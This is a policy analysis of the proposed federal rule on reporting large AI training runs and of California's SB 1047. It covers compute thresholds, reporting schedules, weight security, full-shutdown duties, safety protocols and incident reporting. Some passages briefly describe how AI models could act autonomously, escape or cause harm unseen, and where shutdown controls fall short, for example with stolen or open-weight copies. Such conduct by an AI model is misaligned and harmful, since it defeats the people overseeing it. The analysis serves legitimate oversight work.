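The trigger covered "any AI model", so a company could not have avoided notifying the bureau by arguing that its model was too specialized or too harmless to be a dual-use foundation model. That question would have come up only later, when the bureau asked about the model. The wording also removed the order's suggestion that the duty applied only once a model had crossed the threshold.

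A note in the rule partly settled how to count operations. Chips typically multiply two numbers and add the result to a third in a single step, which the bureau counted as two operations. A company that counted it as one would have reported half as much computing, and a run of 1.8 × 10^26 operations would have seemed to fall below the threshold. For clusters, the rule used peak speed "without sparsity", which excludes the higher speeds chipmakers advertise for calculations that skip zeros.

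### A planned run on the calendar

Notifications were due by email on January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15, and each covered plans for the following six months. Suppose that in March a company decides to start a run of 2 × 10^26 operations on September 1. The timetable might look like this, with the dates of the bureau's own messages invented, since the rule gave the bureau no deadline for sending its questions:

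- April 15: the company notifies the bureau. The notification covers plans up to October 15, so the September run must be in it.
- May 1: the bureau sends its questions. The company has 30 days, until May 31.
- June 10: the bureau finds the answers incomplete. The company has 14 days to correct them, until June 24.
- July 1: the bureau asks for clarification. The company has seven days, until July 8, unless it requests more time.
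- July 15: the company lists the run again in its next notification, which covers plans up to January 15.
- September 1: training begins.

On this schedule, officials would know about the run four and a half months in advance and could have a description of its security before the weights existed. They would not get test results until a later round.

The timetable worked less well for a company that moved quickly, because the government could lose its advance warning. If the company made the decision on July 20, started training on August 1 and used a cluster that could finish the run in a month, its first notification would be due on October 15, about six weeks after training had ended. The company would still have to report the run, since the introduction to the rule made clear that quarterly reports covered activities from the previous quarter.

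After a company's last notification of a qualifying activity, it had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that it had nothing to report. If the September run took place in 2025 and the October 15 notification was the last to include any activity, the confirmations would have continued from January 2026 to July 2027. The bureau could keep track of a developer this way between large runs, which may be more than a year apart.

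The proposal is less clear about what the company was confirming. In the introduction, the bureau described reports affirming that there were no "additions, updates, or changes" to the information already submitted, but the regulation itself required only a statement that the company had no training run or cluster to report. The difference matters most for a model that stays inside the company. If engineers discovered in the spring that a model trained the previous autumn could break into secure networks, the regulation's wording would have let the company report nothing, because using and testing a finished model was not a training run. Under the introduction's version, the company would have had to update its answers. A final rule would have needed to adopt the introduction's version.

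### Changes from the order

Besides adding dates to the order, the rule changed its definition of a computing cluster. It raised the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some clusters with slower connections. It also dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center. Instead, they had to be "transitively connected", meaning that two machines belonged to the same cluster if a chain of fast links joined them through others. Two neighboring sites that a developer used as one could therefore have counted as a single cluster, which the order's definition did not allow. However, the rule still referred to "data center networking", and a company might have argued that this did not include a cable between two cities.

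The bureau dropped models trained mainly on biological sequences from the quarterly system. It kept the order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for them but left them to a separate survey. This division was reasonable because a questionnaire for the maker of a large language model would be a poor fit for a small protein model. However, it left the proposed regulation with no timetable for biological models.

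The most far-reaching change was the definition of training. The bureau defined "training or training run" as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power. It expressly included fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its further training. A developer that used 1.5 × 10^26 operations for reinforcement learning on an existing model would have had to notify the bureau, even though it had not pre-trained a new model.

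The definition did not settle whether to add the stages together. A model with 9 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning, for example, would total 1.1 × 10^26, just over the threshold. The order's threshold applied to a model and the computing used to train it, which suggests adding the two. The rule's threshold applied to a "training run", defined as "any process" of learning, so a company could have treated the stages as two runs that each fell short. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, another trade group, complained about this lack of clarity for the opposite reason, as it wanted the bureau to list the activities that companies did not have to report (CCIA 2024).

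The rule also widened the range of subjects the bureau could ask about. The order already covered training activities and their security, custody of the weights, and red-team results. The bureau added other information about a model's safety and reliability, and any "activities or risks" that raised national security concerns. Under this addition, the bureau could have asked companies how their engineers used a finished model internally, which the order had not required them to describe.

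METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, noticed that the regulation left out the subjects on which the order required companies to report their tests, such as biological weapons and self-replication, though the bureau's explanation included them. METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) asked the bureau to put them back. It also pointed out a drafting error carried over from the order, which required companies to describe how they had worked to "improve performance" on red-team tests, even though better performance on a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon means the model is more dangerous.

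### Burden and frequency

The bureau took comments until October 11, 2024. Industry groups objected mostly to the amount of work. The bureau had estimated a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours per company if 15 companies had to report, the most it expected. SIIA and CCIA both replied that the true figure would be far higher. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) explained that the reports would require work from the staff who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them and forecast customers' demand, and from the lawyers who support them.

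The groups were probably right that 333 hours was too low, but none offered an alternative. That figure divides the bureau's total by the largest possible number of companies, so it is the lowest average, although the Chamber called it the most that the bureau expected any company to spend. If only five companies reported, the same total would come to 1,000 hours each. The bureau also planned to run the reports under a general clearance for its industry surveys. A 2025 notice renewing that clearance, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, put the average response at 11 hours. By the bureau's own estimates, the AI reports would take about 30 times as long as its average survey response.

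Even so, 1,000 hours is roughly half of one employee's working year, and the bureau described the companies as well-resourced. A company planning a run that costs tens of millions of dollars can afford to pay for several times as many hours. SIIA's worry about start-ups is less convincing, since a start-up able to pay for such a run is not short of money. METR considered the requirements "thoughtfully limited in scope" because they would affect few organizations, if any.

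To reduce the work, the Chamber asked for annual reports, and SIIA and CCIA asked for annual or semi-annual ones. CCIA also wanted 60 days instead of 30 to answer the bureau's questions. The bureau chose quarterly reports because they would give the government timely information on a schedule regular enough for companies to plan around. A company with nothing new to report could send a short notice, but CCIA and the Chamber found it unclear how this applied to a cluster that a company had already reported and was still running. CCIA suggested that the company just confirm the cluster was still in operation, which would have had little downside for the government.

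If companies had reported only once a year, on January 15, and covered only the next six months, the Commerce Department would not have learned of a run decided on in February and finished in June until the following January. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, accepted quarterly reports and argued that anything less frequent than every six months would be insufficient. MIRI (2024) proposed tying the interval to the typical length of a large training run, and expected that it might have to shrink as AI systems became useful in AI research. It also wanted companies to give prompt notice of unplanned runs, such as within one business week. Without such a duty, MIRI warned, a developer would have an incentive to start a risky run just after filing a report. Prompt notice would have fixed the problem of the July 20 decision with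 very little extra reporting, since a company with no unplanned runs would have had nothing more to file.

Quarterly reporting also made no allowance for a model that turned out to be more capable than its makers expected. *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale risks, recommends that companies report unforeseen dangerous capabilities within a week of discovering them. This rule would also have covered a company that learns in the spring what its autumn model can do.

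### Keeping the reports secret

Companies and safety organizations agreed that email was a poor way to send the government such information. SIIA objected to encrypting an attachment and then emailing the password separately, because an intruder in the recipient's inbox would have both. It suggested a secure portal like the one the federal cybersecurity agency uses for software makers. METR recommended end-to-end encryption, strict access controls and automated defenses against phishing.

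The bureau acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on collecting and storing it. The rule required email only for the notifications and for statements that a company had nothing to report, and the bureau would have prescribed the form of the detailed answers later. But a foreign intelligence service could learn from a notification alone which company was about to train a very large model, and when.

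CCIA and the Chamber also asked for an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, while SIIA asked the bureau to clarify whether there would be one. The rule already treated every submission as confidential under section 705, so it is hard to see why the bureau would refuse to put the exemption in writing. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) called for the bureau to withdraw the rule altogether, arguing that it abused the Defense Production Act and threatened proprietary information. The Center for AI Policy supported the rule, and its *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) urged Congress to authorize the reports explicitly, which would have addressed the foundation's legal objection.

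MIRI proposed three levels of secrecy. The strictest would protect the location of weights, details of cybersecurity and what MIRI called "algorithmic secrets", meaning discoveries that could let others build powerful models more easily. Test results would go to selected agencies, and general information could circulate more widely. SIIA preferred to limit what the government collected. MIRI anticipated that argument and insisted that the data's sensitivity did not justify weak reporting. Both positions have merit, but SIIA's comment did not weigh a drawback of collecting less: the facts most worth stealing, such as how well a company guards its weights, are among those the government most needs.

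### The choice of trigger

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favors light regulation of technology, agreed that the government would benefit from knowing more about the industry but objected to the threshold. Its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) argued that some models trained with enormous computing power would pose little danger, while better-performing models trained with less would not be covered. It recommended thresholds based on performance and noted that the AI Safety Institute, another part of the Commerce Department, had drafted guidelines that assessed risk by capability.

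MIRI accepted most of the premises. It reported that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. It also said that fine-tuning, outside tools and more computation when answering could make a model more capable without much more training. It still considered computing power the best measure available and recommended that the bureau regularly adjust the threshold based on what it learned from the reports.

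MIRI had the stronger argument for a rule about planned training. A company cannot report in April how well a model will perform if training starts in September. The Center's proposal would have made sense as an addition, so that companies also had to report smaller models whose tests turned out badly. As a replacement, it would have ended the advance notice that set this rule apart from a check at release. How well computing power tracks capability is a separate question, and a weaker link between them would be as much a reason to lower the threshold as to choose a different one.

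The trade groups worried that two companies might count the same training run differently. They asked the bureau to adopt the counting principles of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers. This was a sensible request because the note on multiplications and additions dealt with only one source of disagreement, provided the bureau checked that the developers' principles left out nothing important.

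The Center for Data Innovation also warned that questions about who owned and possessed a model's weights would fit open-source projects badly, because their contributors work informally and across borders. Many software projects work this way, but few of them could train a model with 10^26 operations. Training at that scale requires a person or company to pay for the chips, and that funder could answer the questions.

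### Whether officials could rely on the answers

Supporters worried instead that the government would know only what companies told it. Chaudhry asked for the raw data from red-team tests, including results that testers had discarded as anomalies. Companies usually report averages, which can make a model look safe even if it helps with a biological weapon once in 100 requests. He also wanted anonymous profiles of the testers, to show whether they had relevant expertise or a financial interest in the outcome.

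Chaudhry proposed a confidential channel through which a company's employees could tell the bureau what the company had left out. *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, likewise recommended a voluntary reporting route for staff and third parties. Chaudhry also proposed that the bureau keep a registry of large collections of advanced chips and require chipmakers to report big sales, so that officials could compare the country's hardware with the training that companies disclosed. His registry used the order's definition of a cluster, which would have restored the single-site condition that the bureau had just removed.

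MIRI suggested the longest list of questions. It proposed asking companies how a data center could be shut down in an emergency and who could order the shutdown, and cited a fire at a French data center where cutting the power took three hours. It also proposed asking for companies' internal forecasts of what their models would soon be able to do, and for details of how they were using AI models to speed up their own AI research. MIRI thought the last question already fell within the rule's first topic, activities related to developing a model. If the bureau had agreed, a company would have had to report on a model it never released and on the work the model was doing inside the company.

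## SB 1047: what a developer had to do before training began

Under its proposed rule, the Commerce Department could have asked a company how it protected its model weights, and perhaps how it would stop a training run. SB 1047 would have required the company to protect the weights and have a way to stop the run before training started. The California Legislature sent the bill to Governor Newsom in September 2024. Section 22603(a) listed eight duties that a developer would have had to meet before beginning "to initially train a covered model".

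### Which models the bill covered

SB 1047 covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. Both figures are totals for the training run. Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, mistakenly gives the threshold in operations per second, a speed a million times higher than the bill's minimum for a large computing cluster.

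The developer had to calculate the cost of training from average cloud prices at the start of training, leaving out salaries and data. A company that owned its chips therefore could not have claimed a lower cost on the grounds that it had already paid for the hardware. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, added the cost condition to reassure smaller companies that he was not trying to regulate start-ups, according to Transformer's *Wiener*, a news article on the bill.

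At 2024 prices, the cost threshold was harder to meet than the compute threshold. By Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 operations, a training run would have needed about 1.43 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million. If the price of computing halved, the number of operations needed would double. The dollar amounts would also have risen with inflation in California from 2026.

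A developer could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The number of operations was the harder condition to meet here, since that much computing cost about $21 million at the same price. The company that did the fine-tuning became the new model's developer and took on all the duties. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights "by exposing it to additional data". Reinforcement learning probably fits that description, because the model's graded answers serve as the data, but the bill did not mention it.

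By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Government Operations Agency had to issue regulations updating both thresholds for the number of operations. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the regulations, and the original thresholds stayed in force if the agency did nothing. The agency had to consider the amount of computing that had gone into covered models reasonably likely to cause critical harm, the thresholds in federal law, and the views of academics, companies and open-source developers.

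The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained the reason for this power in *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis of the June draft. The committee thought that better data and designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous. It also thought that models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, in which case testing them all would waste time.

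However, the agency could not change the dollar amounts. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Guide to SB 1047*, a detailed defense of the bill, that the agency could therefore raise the thresholds but not, in effect, lower them. This was already true for new models in 2024. A run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's price, which was below the bill's dollar threshold, so lowering the compute threshold to that level would not have covered any more models. If cheap training had started to produce dangerous models, the legislature would have had to pass another law to cover them.

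### Forecasting that a model would qualify

The duties applied before the model existed, so the developer had to predict from the model's planned size and cost whether it would qualify. An earlier draft let developers exempt a model if they determined before training that it would have no hazardous capabilities. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22", since a developer would have to train the model to find out. The committee agreed that the exemption was confusing and proposed removing it, and the final bill did not include it.

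SB 1047 was clearer about when its rules applied than the executive order's interim threshold was. The bill required developers to act before training a covered model, which makes sense only if a planned model can count as one.

The forecast could still be wrong. Suppose a company plans a run of 1.3 × 10^26 operations, which costs $91 million at Heim and Koessler's price. The early results are good, so it extends the run to 1.5 × 10^26 operations, which costs $105 million. The company has now trained a covered model without doing what the law required before training began.

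The bill had no rule for a training run that was planned to stay below the computing threshold but then crossed it. A developer could rely on its own reasonable assessment of the run's cost, but not of the number of operations. A court would presumably have asked whether the original plan was honest. A company planning a run near the threshold would have done better to comply from the start, since if the run stayed below it, the company would only have done some unnecessary preparation.

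### Copies and modified versions

The developer's duties also applied to "covered model derivatives". These included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software, and copies changed without fine-tuning, for instance by giving the model new tools.

Derivatives also included some fine-tuned copies, but that clause was poorly drafted. According to thezvi, the original developer was meant to remain responsible for a model after a small fine-tune, while a large one would make the fine-tuner responsible. Yet the enrolled text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither a derivative nor a new covered model.

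This was probably an accident. The June draft of the clause had no dollar figure. Calvin explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the $10 million floor was meant to keep people who fine-tune models on a small budget from counting as developers. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The drafters seem to have put the same phrase into both definitions, although only one needed it.

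The mistake mattered because fine-tuning on a small amount of data can change a model a great deal. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens by the committee's estimate. GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures.

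A court would probably have tried to avoid the literal reading, since the bill called for a liberal construction that served its purposes. Even under the literal reading, the developer could not have ignored cheap fine-tuning, because its tests had to address "post-training modifications", a term that included fine-tuning of any size and the removal of safeguards.

The committee also doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety against every change below the 3 × 10^25 threshold. The final bill required only reasonable care, meaning what a careful developer would have done in the circumstances.

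### What counted as critical harm

The developer's precautions had to address the risk of "critical harm", which covered four kinds of event:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them
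- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight, if a person who did the same would have committed a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity

The bill did not define "mass casualties", but it defined critical infrastructure as systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety "in the state". An attack on a power grid elsewhere in the country would therefore have counted as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure only if it also had such an effect in California, though it might have qualified under one of the other headings.

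For a harm to count, a covered model or derivative had to cause or "materially enable" it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find from sources other than covered models. Harm from a model repeating an encyclopedia's account of nerve agents would therefore have been excluded. Calvin contrasts this with a model that draws on obscure virology papers to help someone assemble a biological weapon. The papers are public, but an ordinary person could not use them.

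Another exclusion covered a model that was only part of a larger system and did not materially contribute to the system's ability to do harm. If a criminal used a covered model to write routine emails and another program to attack a water plant, the model's developer was not responsible for the attack.

The bill also excluded harm that the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model had not caused or materially enabled. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide from the bill's supporters, judges would often have asked whether the wrongdoer could have caused the harm anyway. The word "storage" matters for a model in training because, if a thief copied badly guarded weights and used them in an attack, the developer could not have escaped responsibility just by pointing out that it had never released the model.

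### Security against theft and tampering

Before training, the developer had to put in place reasonable administrative, technical and physical protections against unauthorized access, misuse and unsafe modification of the model. Administrative protections might include background checks and rules about who can copy the weights, and physical ones might include guards and locked server rooms. The protections would have had to cover insiders as well as outsiders, since people inside the company can also misuse the model or modify it unsafely.

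The protections had to take account of "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for skilled, well-funded attackers who often work for governments. The bill described them as adversaries who combine methods such as hacking, physical intrusion and deception to get into an organization's systems and stay there. They may steal information at once or wait until they can do more damage.

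SB 1047 required protections that were reasonable and "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model", not protections that could defeat every such attacker. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* stresses that the bill did not prescribe a particular method. But unlike the executive order, the bill did set a minimum, and a developer that left its weights on a poorly protected server would not have met it.

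It was sensible to require good security from the beginning, because an intruder who entered early could have waited for the weights to become valuable or tampered with the training data. The weights are close to random numbers on the first day and not yet worth stealing, and the bill's wording gave a developer some room to begin with lighter protection and strengthen it as the model improved.

### Full shutdown

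The developer also had to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly, which meant stopping the training of the covered model and the operation of any covered models and derivatives it controlled. Cancelling the main training run would not always have been enough, because developers save copies of the weights during training and often test them on other machines, where those copies might still have been running.

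The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs the model; the bill did not require a switch inside the model. In practice, a developer could use a command that ends every job using the weights, with a way to cut the power if the command fails. The bill did not define "promptly". MIRI mentioned a fire at a French data center where it took three hours to cut the power, which suggests that a developer would have needed to rehearse a shutdown.

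SB 1047 required developers to set their own conditions for a shutdown and write them into their safety and security protocols. A developer could have chosen to shut down if it found an intruder in its network, for example, or if a partly trained model did unexpectedly well on a test of making weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, summarized the shutdown duty as an ability to shut models down "in the face of a critical harm", but the enrolled text had no such limit.

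When carrying out a shutdown, the developer had to consider, "as appropriate", whether stopping the model or particular derivatives could disrupt critical infrastructure. For example, if hospitals used one version of a model to manage emergency calls, people could die if it were cut off without warning, so the developer might stop the other versions at once and give the hospitals an hour to switch to a backup. This instruction fits awkwardly with the definition of a full shutdown, because a shutdown that leaves one version running is not yet full. It is best read as letting the developer choose the order and timing. A developer still training its first model would have had little disruption to consider, because the model had no customers.

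SB 1047's shutdown duty covered only the copies of a model that its developer controlled. Open-source developers had feared that the duty would make it illegal to publish weights, because nobody can recall a file that others have downloaded. An earlier draft tried to address this with an exception for certain licenses, but the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the draft was too hard to interpret. The committee replaced the exception with the simpler test of control. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* likewise describes the "kill switch" as covering only the instances a developer controls.

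Developers cannot shut down copies they don't control, so requiring them to do so would have amounted to a ban on open weights. The exclusion was therefore fair to developers, but it also removed the safeguard where it might be needed most. thezvi, who supported the bill, pointed out that open models had received a special exemption and that society might one day need to shut one down and be unable to. Stolen weights pose the same problem, since a developer does not control a thief's copy. In both cases, the developer had to prevent the harm before the weights were released or stolen.

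The bill did not define control, so it would have been unclear who controlled a model in ordinary commercial arrangements. If a cloud company ran a model for its own customers under license from the developer, either company might have been in control. A careful developer would have written into the license a right to stop the model.

### The safety and security protocol

The safety and security protocol was the central document. The bill's definition required it to manage the risks of a covered model and its derivatives throughout their life, and to make compliance a condition of training, operating, possessing or giving outsiders access to them. thezvi joked that a protocol in which Meta dismissed safety would have met this definition as long as Meta's staff had to follow it. The substantive requirements were in the list of what the protocol had to contain.

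The protocol had to set out protections that, if they worked, would amount to reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its requirements had to be objective and specific enough for an outsider to easily check whether the developer had followed them. A promise to "test thoroughly" would have been too vague. The developer could probably have met the standard by committing to test the model's ability to break into networks each time the training compute doubled, and to pause training if the model exceeded a stated score.

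The protocol also had to identify a testing procedure for the model and its derivatives. The procedure could take safeguards into account "as appropriate", so a developer could argue that its model was safe because it refused dangerous requests. But the developer had to describe in detail how the procedure addressed later modifications, including any that removed those refusals. Another clause covered models that could modify themselves or create other covered models.

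Calvin notes that an earlier version of the bill required developers to detail their specific tests before training. The August amendments required them to record those details before deployment instead, because testing often proceeds by trial and error. This was a sensible change, since a developer cannot know before training which weaknesses it will discover later.

Finally, the protocol had to explain how the developer would meet its other obligations and implement its safeguards, when it would carry out a full shutdown, and how it could change the protocol. Brookings saw an advantage in leaving the details to developers, who could adapt them as the technology changed. But this also meant that developers wrote the rules they would have to follow, so a company that reached one of its own conditions for a shutdown could have been tempted to amend that condition.

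Under SB 1047, an amended safety protocol still had to meet the standard of reasonable care, and the developer had to publish any material change. These requirements limited the temptation to loosen the protocol during training but did not remove it, because the developer had 30 days to publish. A company could therefore have loosened a condition and continued training for weeks before the public found out.

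The developer had to follow the protocol as written and designate "senior personnel" to make sure that employees and contractors did too. These staff also had to monitor and report on how the company was carrying out the protocol. The bill did not require a single responsible officer or the publication of anyone's name.

The developer had to review the protocol each year in light of the model's capabilities and industry best practices. The bill listed this duty among those required before training, although an annual review can't be completed in advance. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* more sensibly describes the whole list as applying "prior to and during training".

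The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol prominently and send it to the Attorney General. It could redact material only where reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information that was confidential by law. The Attorney General could ask for the full version, which would then be exempt from public records requests. The developer had to keep the full version, with a record of all changes, until five years after the model was no longer available to the public. The bill set no retention period for a model that the developer never released.

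The last item in section 22603(a) required developers to take reasonable care to implement "other appropriate measures" against critical harm. Completing every other item was no defense if a careful developer would obviously have done more. Developers also had to consider guidance from bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, though they did not have to follow it.

### What cluster operators had to do

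Section 22604 placed duties on anyone who operated a large computing cluster and let customers use enough of it to train a covered model. The minimum computing and networking speeds matched the executive order's, but the machines did not have to be in one data center.

The operator needed written procedures for finding out who the customer was, how it paid, how to contact it and what it wanted the machines for. It also had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, and to repeat these checks each time a returning customer used enough computing power to train one. It had to keep the customer's IP addresses and the time of each login, and keep records of its own compliance for seven years in case the Attorney General asked for them.

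SB 1047's identity checks applied to both domestic and foreign customers of computing clusters, while those planned in the executive order applied only to foreign customers. However, SB 1047 did not require cluster operators to report anyone to the government on their own initiative.

The bill did not say over what period a customer's computing had to be "sufficient to train a covered model". A customer using a quarter of a cluster at the threshold could perform 10^26 operations in about four months, so an operator could not look only at customers who rented the whole cluster. Customers' spending would have been a simpler guide, because a customer spending less than $10 million at market prices could not be training a covered model, even by fine-tuning one.

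The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources that the customer was using to train or operate models. The developer and the operator could therefore each stop a training run on rented machines independently. If a developer owned its cluster and had no outside customers, only the developer would have had a duty to be able to stop the run. The operator's duty also partly addressed the developer's inability to shut down copies of a model with open weights. If someone else downloaded a dangerous model and ran it on a large rented cluster, the original developer could not stop it, but the operator could turn off the machines.

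### From the decision to the first day

Suppose SB 1047 had become law, and in March 2026 a company decides to train a model with 400 billion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 2.4 × 10^26 operations, which would cost $168 million at Heim and Koessler's price. The model will meet both conditions, so the company writes down its calculation. The bill did not require a written record, but the company would need one to show that its cost assessment was reasonable.

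In April the company chooses the senior staff who will be responsible for the protocol, and they begin drafting it. The security team spends the early summer restricting access to the training code and the storage that will hold the weights. In July the company signs a contract for a cluster twice the threshold size, which can finish the run in about five weeks at 40% of its peak speed. The cluster's operator checks the company's identity and asks what it plans to train. In August engineers practice shutting down a small run and every copy of the resulting model, and lawyers decide what to redact from the protocol.

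When training begins on September 1, the following must exist:

- working protections against theft, misuse and tampering, suited to attackers as capable as a foreign intelligence service
- a tested way to stop the run and any copies of the model under the company's control
- the complete protocol, with its testing procedure, shutdown conditions and rules for amendment
- a redacted copy that the public can read, which the Attorney General has also received
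- senior staff with responsibility for compliance
- any further precautions that reasonable care requires
- the cluster operator's records on the company, and the operator's own means of shutting down the machines

The bill also required developers to tell employees working on covered models about their whistleblower rights, though it did not tie that notice to the start of training.

SB 1047 would not have required a company to tell the state that a training run was starting, so thezvi's claim that under the bill "we know when such models are being trained" was only partly true. A company publishing its first protocol would have revealed that it planned to train a covered model. For its next model, it could probably have relied on the same document, since the bill's definition of a protocol referred to covered models in the plural. The bill did call for a "written and separate" protocol,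 but did not specify what it had to be separate from. Unless that meant a new protocol for every model, the Attorney General could have held a full account of a company's precautions without knowing that another run was under way. The Commerce Department's quarterly notifications would have supplied that information.

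## SB 1047: use inside the company, audits and penalties

A developer that met the duties in section 22603(a) could have trained and tested its model. Before doing anything else with the model, it would have had to meet a second set of duties in section 22603(b). Section 22603(c) would have forbidden uses that were too dangerous. Both subsections would have applied even if the company never released the model.

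### When the duties began

The text that the California Legislature passed required a developer to meet the second set of duties before the earlier of two events. One was using a covered model or derivative for anything "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model or to legal compliance. The other was making the model available for commercial, public or "foreseeably public" use.

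For most companies this would have been internal use. Testing whether a model can help design a pathogen is evaluation, and having it grade its own answers during reinforcement learning is training. Using it to fix bugs in the company's payroll software is neither. The exception for training applied only to training the covered model itself, so a developer would have had to meet the duties before using the model to help build its successor.

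The word "exclusively" prevented a company from excusing ordinary internal use as evaluation. A company that gave the model to 2,000 employees for their daily work would learn how the model behaves, but if it also kept the code they produced with it, evaluation was not its only purpose.

It is less clear how the bill would have applied to copies saved partway through training. A copy trained with only 8 × 10^25 operations would arguably not yet have been a covered model, because the definition required more than 10^26, so a company could have argued that its engineers were free to use it. A court might have answered that the bill treated the whole run as the training of one covered model, as it already did when it imposed duties before training began.

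### What the developer had to do before first use

The developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It also had to record the specific tests it used and their results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. An outsider would presumably have needed the questions, the scoring rules and the model version, so a note that the model had "passed biosecurity testing" would not have been enough. The developer had to make these records "as and when reasonably possible", which may have let it finish them after use began.

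Next, the developer had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. For a model that only employees use, these might include cutting it off from the internet or requiring a person to approve each command it runs.

The last of these duties was to take reasonable care that the model's actions, and any critical harms they caused, could be reliably attributed to it. Inside a company, a developer could do much of this by giving the model its own accounts and keeping detailed logs. Otherwise, if the model deleted a database while using an employee's login, investigators might blame the employee. An earlier draft also required developers to be able to trace harmful actions to "any user responsible", but amendments that the California Assembly's privacy committee proposed in June 2024 removed those words.

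Section 22603(c) then prohibited the developer from using or releasing the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The prohibition depended on this risk, not only on the capabilities examined in the assessment, so a developer could have used a very capable model if its safeguards were good enough. For example, a model able to break into a power grid's control systems might have been permitted on an isolated network under close supervision, but prohibited if hundreds of employees could run it with open internet access.

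The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which gives an engineer little guidance on whether to start using a model. The committee expected the prohibition to apply only in extreme cases. The developer would have made the initial judgment itself, because no official had to approve its assessment before use began.

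The section did not apply to a product or service to the extent that its requirements strictly conflicted with the developer's contract with a federal agency. The model's other uses remained covered.

### How internal use came into the bill

For much of 2024 the prohibition did not clearly cover internal use. The wording changed as follows:

- June 5: the developer had to test the model when training ended, but the safeguards and the prohibition applied only to "commercial, public, or widespread use".
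- June 18: the committee proposed requiring an assessment and safeguards before "using" a model or making it available for commercial or public use. The prohibition covered only commercial or public use.
- July 3: the official digest of the amended bill, reproduced by the legislation tracker Plural Policy, still described a prohibition on using a model "commercially or publicly".
- August 22: the duties and the prohibition both applied to any purpose not exclusively related to training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance.

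In its analysis of the July version, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted that the restriction did not mention private use and concluded that the effect on companies using in-house models was unclear. The firm also listed the assessment as a duty before commercial or public use. Under the committee's broader June wording, a company arguably had to assess an in-house model too, but could then use it even if the results were bad.

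The June wording was also circular if read literally, because it required a developer to assess a model before "using" it, and a developer cannot assess a model without running it. The final phrase solved both problems by exempting training and evaluation and covering every other use.

The change came in August, more likely in the amendments of August 19 than in those of August 22. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists no version between July 3 and August 19, and the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024) shows the final phrase in the August 22 text. The supporters' section-by-section summary, which appears to date from August 19, describes duties before "using or releasing" a model and does not limit use to commercial or public use. The exact phrase could still have been added on August 22.

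Legislators therefore had at least six days to review the new trigger before the final votes. According to FastDemocracy's bill history, the Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's amendments 30 to 9 the next day.

### Incident reports

The developer had to tell the Attorney General about each "artificial intelligence safety incident" affecting a covered model, or any derivative the developer controlled, within 72 hours. That period began when the developer learned of the incident or had enough facts to reasonably believe one had occurred.

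An incident had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, and it had to do so through at least one of the following:

- a model autonomously engaging in behavior other than at a user's request
- theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access to or escape of a model's weights
- the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, including those that limit changes to the model
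- unauthorized use of a model to cause or materially enable a critical harm

This duty could apply during training because it did not depend on the model being in use. A developer that found an intruder copying the weights of a half-trained model would probably have had to report it.

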